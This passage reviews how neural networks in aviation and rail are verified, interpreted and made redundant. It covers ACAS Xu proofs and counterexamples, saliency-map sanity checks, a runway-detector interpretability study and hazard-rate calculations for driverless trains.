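| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Failed | 11 |
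| 9. Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

The 171 checks produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and five timeouts, and the completed checks took about ten days of computing. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault, where the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The other 35 counterexamples came from a fault in property 2 itself, and the researchers judged them acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

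Boniol and colleagues later checked the same properties on an exact copy of the table and found that four of them fail for at least one previous advisory. Two of these, properties 5 and 7, fail only after previous advisories that the 2017 checks did not include. Property 1 is harder to reconcile, since Katz and colleagues proved it for 41 networks, but the table those networks were trained to copy violates it after three of the five previous advisories.

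A property can also hold but do little for safety. Under the bounds of property 3, the two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time, and researchers count anything within 500 feet at the same height as a near mid-air collision. The proof shows that the network detects the danger at that moment, but the drone would have needed to turn much earlier to avoid it.

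### From one decision to a whole encounter

During an encounter, the system issues a new advisory every second. Each turn changes the positions of the aircraft and therefore the network's next inputs. Closed-loop verification covers this cycle. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had yet proved that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

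Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under the generous assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the drone obeyed each advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards, calculating where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They kept only the positions from which the networks would have ordered the turn that led to the collision, then went back another second. If they could trace a group back to a point where the intruder was still out of range, they had found a starting position that leads to a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

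The method found collisions within a minute, and these also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one, the drone was already moving out of the path of an aircraft coming up behind it, and the network turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran could prove safety against intruders at any speed in the system's range only for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and they found a collision with the drone flying at 964. A second proof covered only a drone at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185. Both proofs apply only to the version with rounded inputs.

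They also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in earlier testing of the system. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different heights and were converging, the average was 0.07, so about 93 per cent of batches would contain none. A developer relying on one batch would probably have concluded that these encounters were safe. The collisions occurred even though the networks had passed most of the checks of single decisions. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result does not show that the table-based ACAS Xu is unsafe.

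### Ideal arithmetic and real computers

Most verifiers analyse a network as if computers calculated with unlimited precision. In practice, computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic in its own calculations, for speed. It regularly measures the accumulated error and corrects any that grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct proof.

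Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the problem arises in practice by finding inputs to a trained network that broke properties a verifier had declared proved. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on the precision or order of a computer's calculations. All the verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour.

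Building such a network takes deliberate sabotage, so an honest developer faces less risk. Ordinary rounding mainly matters when two scores are almost equal. Even so, the organisers of an annual contest for verification tools accidentally found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Aircraft manufacturers can reduce the problem by choosing one processor and one order of operations, then verifying the network as it will run on that processor.

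### Letting the table take over

Unlike a runway detector, ACAS Xu has a table that already gives the right answer for a huge number of situations. In 2021, researchers from Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and other organisations used this to build a hybrid of the network and the table, described in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They divided the range of inputs into small boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. They stored the table's answer for every box where they could not prove agreement. In flight, the system uses the table's answer if the current situation falls in a stored box, and the network's answer otherwise.

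This is the kind of conventional backup that EASA listed in 2020, but it needs no second sensor to detect a mistake in flight, because the developers found every possible disagreement beforehand. The demonstration covered only aircraft at the same height, each flying at one fixed speed, and still required 304,000 boxes.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, replaces the proofs with an exhaustive test. The situations in the lookup table are spaced at fixed intervals and are called grid points. The researchers ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. They used two simplified public systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, and tried many network designs to find the smallest combination of networks and stored corrections. The last row of the table below is a calculation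 for comparison. One MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the backup | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

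The combined system gives the table's answer at every grid point. The researchers trained and tested on the same complete data because there are no unseen grid points to generalise to. Both systems respond in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while ACAS X needs an answer only once a second.

The guarantee does not cover situations between grid points. The system rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original table blends the scores of neighbouring points, so the two can give different advisories. HCAS also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that covering the full range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in each part of HCAS.

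At the scale of HCAS and VCAS, the networks contribute almost nothing to the size savings. The savings look larger than they are because the researchers compare their results with the 4,096 MiB needed by a table-based ACAS X, a much larger system that also stores scores. A plain list of the HCAS and VCAS advisories would be smaller than either safety net. Better storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB.

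Boniol and colleagues used binary decision diagrams instead of a network to compress the larger ACAS Xu tables. These diagrams are chains of yes-or-no questions that merge wherever they lead to the same answers. They reduced each 944 MB table to less than 3 MB and reproduced every advisory exactly. The researchers could also check properties directly on the diagrams. Like the safety nets, the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when it faces several intruders at once, so the diagrams are not yet a full replacement.

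### Why camera images are harder

The size of the largest network a verifier can handle depends partly on how much the inputs may vary. Katz and colleagues tested whether one ACAS Xu network would keep giving the same advisory when its inputs changed slightly. For one starting point, the proof took 6 seconds when each rescaled input could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

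Verifiers have become much faster since then. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks, some of which had originally taken days. It also included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights and one network with 138 million. The tasks for the largest network involved limited changes to the pixels of particular photographs, so even proving them all would cover only images very close to those photographs. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on another round, which also compared tools on speed and the size of problem they could handle.

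The networks in these competitions are often simpler than those a vehicle would use. For example, the 2025 object detector was a cut-down version of a well-known design and took images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Each square that PilotEye's network processes has almost 100 times as many pixels.

The deeper problem is writing the property to be proved, and faster tools would not solve it. Engineers can express "the intruder is directly ahead" as limits on a few numbers, but they can't express "there is a runway in the picture" as limits on pixels, because nobody can define every way a runway may look. If they had an exact test for which pixel patterns show a runway, they would have little need for a neural network to find one.

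Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower, for example that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel in one photograph changes by a tiny amount. Such a proof helps to rule out sudden jumps in the output, but it does not apply to the same runway in snow. Even ordinary camera movement is difficult to cover. One set of tasks in the 2025 competition involved moving an indoor camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

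Another approach is to describe the scene with a few numbers and have a second neural network generate the image from them. The 2025 competition included a system that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its developers joined it to an image generator whose four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can check statements such as "if the aircraft is left of the centre line, the system steers right" for every position in a range. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a wet taxiway at sunset.

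## A runway-recognition network examined from the inside

Researchers can examine which image features a trained network responds to and judge whether those features are sensible evidence of a runway. This is useful because nobody can define a runway in pixels precisely enough to prove that a network will find one. A detector that depends on painted markings and tarmac edges is easier to trust than one that depends on the colour of the surrounding fields, even if both score well in tests.

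### A classifier built to be wrong

EASA's example of a wrong cue, a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, apparently comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). EASA doesn't mention that the researchers created this flaw deliberately, by training the classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

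They then tested whether an explanation would expose the flaw. Their method, LIME, hides parts of an image in many combinations, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each part a weight. In an image of a husky that the classifier had labelled a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested snow as a possible cue. After seeing the explanations, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations helped, but the researchers had included two revealing mistakes, and almost half the students had already thought of snow.

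### Heat maps and randomised weights

Many explanations of image networks take the form of a heat map, a picture that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output. If *F* is the network's score for "runway" and *xᵢ* is the brightness of pixel *i*, the simplest heat map gives that pixel the value

heat*ᵢ* = |∂*F*/∂*xᵢ*|,

which is large where a slight change in brightness would change the score a lot. A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative values while working back through the layers, which produces a crisper picture. Another, Grad-CAM, works from one of the last layers and marks broader regions.

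Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a heat map reflects what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output. The simple heat maps and those from Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when no trained weights remained.

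In a second check, the researchers shuffled the training labels and made networks memorise them. These networks could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it might for a network that had learned to recognise digits. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures. A heat map that only traced edges would therefore outline a runway neatly and look like excellent evidence that the network had recognised it.

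Later work made the checks less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a heat map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also pointed out that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so an accurate map should partly survive. That is a good reason not to rank methods by this test, but it doesn't explain why some maps survived when every layer was randomised.

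Researchers can also blur or remove the marked areas and see how much the output changes. When Binder and colleagues tried this, guided backpropagation did better than the simple heat map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that such results depend on how large the removed areas are and what replaces them, and that changes too small to see can alter an image's heat map. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks. They found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, don't reliably carry over to the newer vision transformers.

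Even an accurate heat map may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on planted cues, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray or a blurred background. They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who weren't warned about possible cues failed to detect the problem with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. Among those who were warned, only a method that tests for a named concept helped, and only when the cue was visible. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it didn't. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues after all.

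### Finding the corners of a runway

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026), Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford University tried to examine a network's internal numbers directly instead of drawing a heat map over its input. They trained the network, a vision transformer, to locate the four corners of a runway. A conventional program can compare those corners with the runway's known dimensions and calculate the aircraft's position.

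The images came from LARDv2, a public collection that Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) describe in *LARD 2.0*. It contains about 110,000 computer-generated views of runways at 260 major airports, from 6 kilometres to 280 metres before the runway threshold, all in good weather. Half of the airports are for training and half for testing, so no runway appears in both. The images come from five sources, which combine satellite pictures and flight simulators in different ways. When Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the X-Plane simulator, it did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on all others, so a network can easily learn the look of one source. Valentin and colleagues used four of the sources and cropped each image so that it contained the runway.

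Their network divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 square patches. After many layers in which the patches exchange information, the network represents each patch *p* by a list of 384 numbers, *z_p*. A very small final step, called the head, turns these lists into corner positions. For each corner, the head multiplies every patch's list by a set of weights *w* to get a score, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

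α*_p* = exp(*w* · *z_p*) / Σ*_q* exp(*w* · *z_q*),
corner position = Σ*_p* α*_p* *c_p*,

where *c_p* is the centre of patch *p*. If two neighbouring patches have a share of one half each, the predicted corner lies midway between their centres. The head has only about 1,500 weights, so almost all the work of recognising the runway must happen before it, in the lists. That makes the lists a sensible place to look.

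The network's median error on the test images was 1.9 pixels. Its mean error was 4.4 pixels, compared with 1.6 on the training images. Valentin and colleagues consider the median acceptable. But they say that errors above two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, so the median leaves almost no margin.

### Breaking a patch into components

A person can't read much from 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues assumed that each list is a sum of a few recurring patterns, which they call atoms. A patch at the end of a runway might combine an atom for painted markings, one for a tarmac edge and one for the greenish tint of a satellite picture. Sparse dictionary learning searches for a set of atoms *d* that can rebuild every list:

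*z_p* ≈ *x₁d₁* + *x₂d₂* + … + *x₅₁₂d₅₁₂*,

where at most eight of the 512 amounts *x* may differ from zero. The algorithm, K-SVD, starts with a rough set of atoms and finds the best eight for each list. It then adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error, and repeats both steps. With eight atoms per list, the finished dictionary reproduced more than 90 per cent of the variation in the lists, measured mainly on the patches that mattered most to the head.

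Valentin and colleagues then divided the atoms into "contentful" ones, which should represent the runway and its surroundings, and "stylistic" ones, which should represent the look of an image source. They didn't label the atoms by hand. For each atom, they measured how often it was active in each of the four sources and calculated

variation = standard deviation of the four rates / mean of the four rates.

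An atom active in 10 per cent of patches from every source has a variation of 0. An atom active in 20 per cent of X-Plane patches and no patches from the other sources has a variation of about 1.7. The half of the atoms with the lowest variation counted as contentful.

The researchers used human inspection afterwards as a check, displaying the patches that most strongly activated eight atoms, which they had partly selected. The four contentful atoms responded to features such as threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and the four stylistic ones to features such as textures and rendering faults.

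### Whether predictions depend on the right components

To measure how much the head relied on each atom, Valentin and colleagues multiplied how strongly the head's weights respond to the atom by the atom's average strength across all patches. Averaged over five training runs, contentful atoms accounted for 82 per cent of the total and stylistic atoms for 18 per cent.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the same measurement on a weaker network gave almost the same result. The main network had started from weights trained on a large collection of other images. The weaker one started from random weights and had a mean test error of 7.4 pixels, yet contentful atoms still accounted for 80 per cent of its total. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't explain why one network performs better than the other.

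The study also gives no figure for a head with random weights, the kind of comparison that exposed the weak heat maps in 2018. Atoms that appear in all four sources may simply be active more often, which would raise their share regardless of what the head had learned. The measure can also count atoms that have no effect. If an atom is equally strong in every patch, it raises all the scores by the same amount, so the shares stay the same and the predicted corner doesn't move. Removing one atom at a time and checking whether the corners shift would be a more direct test, which the researchers leave for future work.

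The dictionary may not match the patterns the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders, a related way of learning dictionaries used mostly on language models. On artificial data made from 3,200 known patterns, the dictionaries reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the patterns. The fourth, which like K-SVD strictly limits the number of active atoms, recovered 43 per cent. On a real language model, dictionaries with partly random directions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), three of six standard tests did not detect that a dictionary's directions had been shuffled. Good reconstruction and plausible pictures are therefore weak evidence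 that the runway atoms are right, although none of these results shows that they are wrong.

### A monitor for missing features

Valentin and colleagues also used the atoms to build a runtime monitor. They call an input "out of model scope", or OOMS, if the network hasn't found the features it needs to make a prediction. The monitor averages the patch lists, giving the most weight to the patches that determined the corners, and finds the eight atoms that best rebuild the average. It then calculates

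P(in scope) = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*b* + Σβ*ⱼaⱼ*)),

where *aⱼ* is 1 if atom *j* is active and 0 if it isn't. The training procedure keeps every β at zero or above and *b* at zero or below. The monitor therefore leans towards rejecting an image, and each useful atom it finds can only make acceptance more likely. In a typical version, only 34 of the 512 atoms had any weight, and 78 per cent of those were contentful.

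A check against the ODD covers only the stated conditions, so it could accept the earlier example of a snow-covered runway on a clear day. The OOMS monitor might still reject the image because the atoms for painted markings would be inactive. An investigator could also use the monitor's output to identify the inactive atoms, which would be more informative than a general warning that the image is unusual.

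The researchers tested the monitor on crops of the same LARDv2 images in which all four runway corners lay outside the picture, but not on snow. Given a random crop with a runway and a random crop without one, the monitor scores the first higher 96 per cent of the time. The rates of missed faults and false alarms also depend on where developers set the limit. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a limit that caught 95 per cent of the crops without a runway would also reject about 20 per cent of those with one.

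A crop without a runway is also a fairly easy case. If the network mistook a taxiway for a runway, the atoms for edges and markings might well be active, and the monitor would accept the mistake because it relies on the same internal numbers as the network. It would probably also accept the wrong runway of a parallel pair, since both have the right features. About 64 per cent of the LARDv2 images show airports with parallel runways, and the researchers had to paint a coloured square in the corner of those images to tell the network which runway to find.

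### What EASA asked for

Valentin and colleagues say they are the first to produce concrete evidence of the kind EASA's guidance requires about a network's internal "situation representation". They interpret the guidance to mean that developers should monitor a system's input, output and internal representation, and they rightly note that the last of these has received the least attention.

The objectives cited for it, however, are coded as human factors, which EASA covers separately from AI assurance, in a chapter that includes cooperation between people and AI. There, a situation representation probably means something a crew could share, such as which runway the aircraft is approaching and how far away it is. A list of active atoms would need a lot of translation before a pilot could learn that from it. The guidance is also not binding, so developers can't assume a certification team would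 accept this evidence.

The study offers promising but narrow evidence for certification. People inspected only eight atoms, and only the patches that activated each one most strongly, so an atom that seems to represent "threshold marking" may respond to something else at lower strengths. All five training runs used the same design and task, and the researchers have yet to check whether retraining produces the same atoms. If it doesn't, a developer who retrains the network might have to justify a new dictionary to the certification team.

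A more basic weakness is that the definition of "contentful" depends entirely on what the image sources have in common. If four collections of photographs all showed wolves in snow, an atom for snow would be equally active in all of them and so count as contentful. Valentin and colleagues suggest that clear skies may be such a case in LARDv2, where every image shows good weather. Real photographs could expose some of these shared cues, and the first version of LARD included labelled footage of real landings, with a separate set of difficult cases.

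## A driverless freight train with several imperfect detectors

Looking inside the runway network gave some idea of which features it used, but not how often it would fail. Railway researchers have tried to calculate a failure rate without explaining each network. They combine several detectors so that one can catch what another misses. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this approach to a freight train with nobody on board. Its result is a design calculation, not a record of trains in service.

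Railways describe how automated a train is by its grade of automation (GoA). At GoA 1 a driver controls the train. At GoA 2 the train drives itself between stations while a driver supervises. GoA 3 has staff on board but no driver in the cab, and GoA 4 needs no staff on board. Some metros have run at GoA 4 for decades because barriers and platform doors keep people off the track. An open line has level crossings, fallen trees and trespassers, so a GoA 4 train there has to detect obstacles itself.

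The railway version of a failure-rate target is the tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous failure. Here the dangerous failure is a report of "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. Gleirscher and colleagues assume a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly one such failure a year in a fleet of 1,000 trains running continuously. They justify it partly by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They also cite ATO-RISK, a German research project, but Braband notes in *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation* that the project's contract excluded safety targets for technical components, so the limit is not an official requirement.

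### From one channel to six

A channel is a camera with a program that looks for obstacles in its images. Each module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A simple program called a voter reports an obstacle if either channel finds one, so the module normally misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it. The complete system has three modules and another voter, which brakes the train unless all three modules report that the track is clear.

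The assessment has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could lead to a missed obstacle.
2. Test each channel to estimate how often it misclassifies an obstacle.
3. Test whether the two channels in a module make their mistakes independently.
4. Calculate how often a module misses an obstacle, using a model that includes faults in the cameras, programs and voter.
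5. Combine three modules and compare the result with the tolerable hazard rate.

For the fourth step, Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with probability

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

They also assume that the train encounters an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, or 2/24 times an hour. One module's hazard rate is then

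(2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

about one missed obstacle every ten months. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, apparently a slip.) Two independent modules would reach 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, still just above the limit. With three, the rate is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 300 times better than required. Six detectors that each miss one obstacle in 25 have become a system that would miss one in about 330,000 years of continuous running.

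A drawback of the design is that a false alarm from any channel can stop the train. If each of the six channels raised one false alarm every 100 hours, at different times, the train would stop needlessly about once every 17 hours.

### Where the error rate comes from

Gleirscher and colleagues chose the 4 per cent as an example value and did not measure it on a detector of their own. Published results at the time suggested that neither kind of channel would get below 2 per cent.

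To estimate the real figure, they propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many draws someone needs to collect every item in a set. With ℓ equally likely items, the average is

ℓ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/ℓ),

or about 29 draws for ten items. In the proposed test, the items are groups of obstacle images that the network treats alike. Within a group, one image can change gradually into another without the network ever switching to "no obstacle". Testers draw random images from a large collection until every known group has appeared. They then suppose that there is one more group, which the network overlooks, and calculate how many further draws would probably reveal it.

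It takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one obstacle from a group that makes up one in 1,000, by the same reasoning as for failure-free testing. But if the collection contains no mattresses, no number of draws will show that the network overlooks them.

### What fog does to the multiplication

The benefit of combining detectors depends on how independent their errors are, as with EASA's idea of using one network to check another. Two detectors that each miss 1 obstacle in 100 together miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but nearly 1 in 100 if almost all the misses happen in fog that makes both cameras fail. Testing each detector separately would give the same miss rate in both cases.

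Engineers call a shared reason for failure a common cause. Its effect depends on the correlation between the errors, ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both detectors always miss the same obstacles. If each misses a share *p*,

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The table applies this to the pair above and to the two channels in each freight-train module. The last column assumes that the three modules remain independent of one another.

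| Correlation within a pair | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 100 | Freight train's hazard rate per hour, if each channel misses 4 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.6 | 1 in 170 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The design tolerates a modest correlation between errors, but at a correlation of 0.6 it misses its target by a factor of 12. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured similar correlations between pairs of neural networks. Even with different training data, designs and starting weights, the networks' errors had a correlation of 0.58 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on small photographs. The networks and images were much simpler than those a train would use. Errors may well be less correlated between a neural network and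 a conventional program, but this would need to be measured.

A cause shared by all six channels matters even more. At two encounters a day, the target allows all six to miss together only about once in 830,000 encounters. Showing that directly would take about 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss, or 3,400 years for one train. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude more generally that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. In 1993, Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to voting between conventional programs.

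### The case for independent errors

Gleirscher and colleagues give each channel its own camera, processor, power supply and wiring, which protects well against hardware faults. In bad weather, they expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become blank or noisy and trigger an emergency stop. This should work in dense fog, but in thinner fog the nearest rails may look normal while a person 200 metres away is invisible, with no obvious fault in either camera's images.

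The two programs may still evaluate images in a similar way. To check, Gleirscher and colleagues would use an explanation method to mark the pixels that were essential to each program's answer, then apply a standard statistical test for a relationship between the two sets of marks. If there is one, developers retrain or redesign the network. Explanations are therefore still used in the safety case, as evidence that the two detectors differ.

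This is the weakest part of the argument. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their marks should be related. If the marks are unrelated, one detector may be responding to the background. Detectors with unrelated marks may also miss the same obstacle, since a grey boulder on grey ballast at dusk is hard for any camera-based program to detect. The proposed test also doesn't compare channels in different modules, which the calculation assumes are independent.

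Comparing the detectors' mistakes would be more direct. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) offers such a measure, based on the average share of outputs that every detector gets wrong. It can reveal only shared mistakes that are common enough to occur in the test images.

Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to reduce the hazard rate further. Radar can keep working when sunlight blinds a camera, so adding it removes some common causes of failure. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that different sensors can still fail together. If the calibration that aligns them is wrong, each sensor appears to work correctly, but their combined data puts objects in the wrong place.

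EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling safety, accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults, but not against mistakes built into software or learned in training. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore turn to UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets an applicant account for learned errors. They describe their design as "already certifiable today", but that claim is too strong, because they assume the error rates in their calculation and largely assume that the detectors fail independently.

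### Train drivers as the benchmark

European law offers another way to set the target. Under Regulation 402/2013, an applicant can show that a risk is acceptable by following established codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already proven in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Tagiew and Balaji argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) that a human driver can serve as the similar system. Both work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, but the paper is not an official position.

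The comparison is simplest for ordinary cameras, which experts accept as similar to the human eye. A system that also uses radar or lidar needs an additional argument. Camera-only designs therefore have the easiest legal route, although they are the most vulnerable to fog.

How well drivers appear to perform depends heavily on the measure used. In German field experiments, drivers typically noticed a person at 240 metres by day, 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket, and less than 60 metres by night. Accident records from one European region suggest that drivers avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility and 12 per cent overall. Trains take a long time to stop, so a driver may see an obstacle and still hit it. A detector could therefore avoid as many collisions as drivers do while noticing people much later.

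Tagiew and Balaji add 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators, who sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube near the track. The published data give reaction times and distances but not the number of cubes missed, so they can't be used to work out the human equivalent of the 4 per cent. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear, which probably made them more alert than on an uneventful journey. The law permits a target based on human performance, but there seems to be no agreed figure yet.

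### What safe.trAIn could and could not show

The German project safe.trAIn, which ended in March 2025, tried to build a safety case for a driverless regional train. *safe train*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes a GoA 4 system developed as a concept and validated in a virtual test field. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, by Siemens researchers Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), explains the method. The project listed 22 ways in which AI could undermine safety, such as wrong labels or unrepresentative data. Developers had to turn each relevant concern into specific requirements and show evidence that the system met them. Experts set thresholds where possible.

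Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing methods sufficient for many concerns, including lack of explainability. That seems optimistic, given that some heat maps looked much the same after everything a network had learned was removed. They acknowledge that the project couldn't show that results from synthetic images would carry over to real ones, or that the detector would be reliable in rare and difficult cases. They also acknowledge that it did not address uncertainty in the network's outputs. Those gaps matter for the freight-train design too, because several detectors are most likely to fail together in rare and difficult cases.

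The work contributed to standards. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, reports that it initiated one specification on terminology and another on the ODD. Neither topic covers how reliably a system must detect a person on the track.

A European safety analysis of other automatic train functions also relies on independence. In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste and Viacava (2025) count existing safeguards, such as the equipment that stops a train from speeding, as protection and assume that they are fully independent of the new functions. They could not confirm that the lowest safety grade was suitable for the module that drives the train. A separate part of the programme covers perception.

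### Trials in 2025 and 2026

*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes 49 GoA 4 runs by an empty Dutch passenger train between June and September 2025, covering about 392 kilometres. A safety driver was on board throughout, ready to take over. Engineers had planned to use a mixture of sensors and methods, but relied only on the stereo camera to detect obstacles while the train was moving, partly because they doubted the lidar unit's reliability. The trial therefore did not test the kind of redundancy that the freight-train calculation depends on.

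The camera reliably detected a mannequin in a reflective vest at 50 metres. With one second to react and maximum braking of 1.1 metres per second squared, the distance needed to stop from speed *v* is

*v* × 1 + *v*²/(2 × 1.1).

The train needs 50 metres to stop at 34 kilometres per hour and 247 metres at 80, a speed it reached. On the faster parts of the route, it could not have stopped in time for a person first detected at 50 metres. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 kilometres per hour outside yards and stations.

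No missed obstacles were reported in the moving tests, which took place at 20 kilometres per hour in daylight and dry weather. The trial included at least ten runs with mannequins. A detector that missed one mannequin in five would still have about an 11 per cent chance of detecting the mannequin in all ten runs, so the results demonstrate the system but do not establish its failure rate. When the perception computer failed, the train braked and remained stopped, as intended.

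In Germany, the AutomatedTrain project ran a driverless train at up to 40 kilometres per hour at a test centre. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) describes a second train, on the Stuttgart network, that ran the detector in shadow mode on real journeys. TÜV Süd, an independent assessor, reviewed the requirements and system architecture. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* presents the work as preparation for standards and later approval.

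Railways have moved more cautiously in approved service. *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains* (Higgins, 2026) reports that the Swiss authority approved a system in which the driver still supervises. The railway planned to introduce GoA 4 by the end of 2026, but only inside its depot. A German project announced in December 2025 also focuses on depots, but with a person in control remotely. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025) describes the project's AI obstacle detector as a support system.

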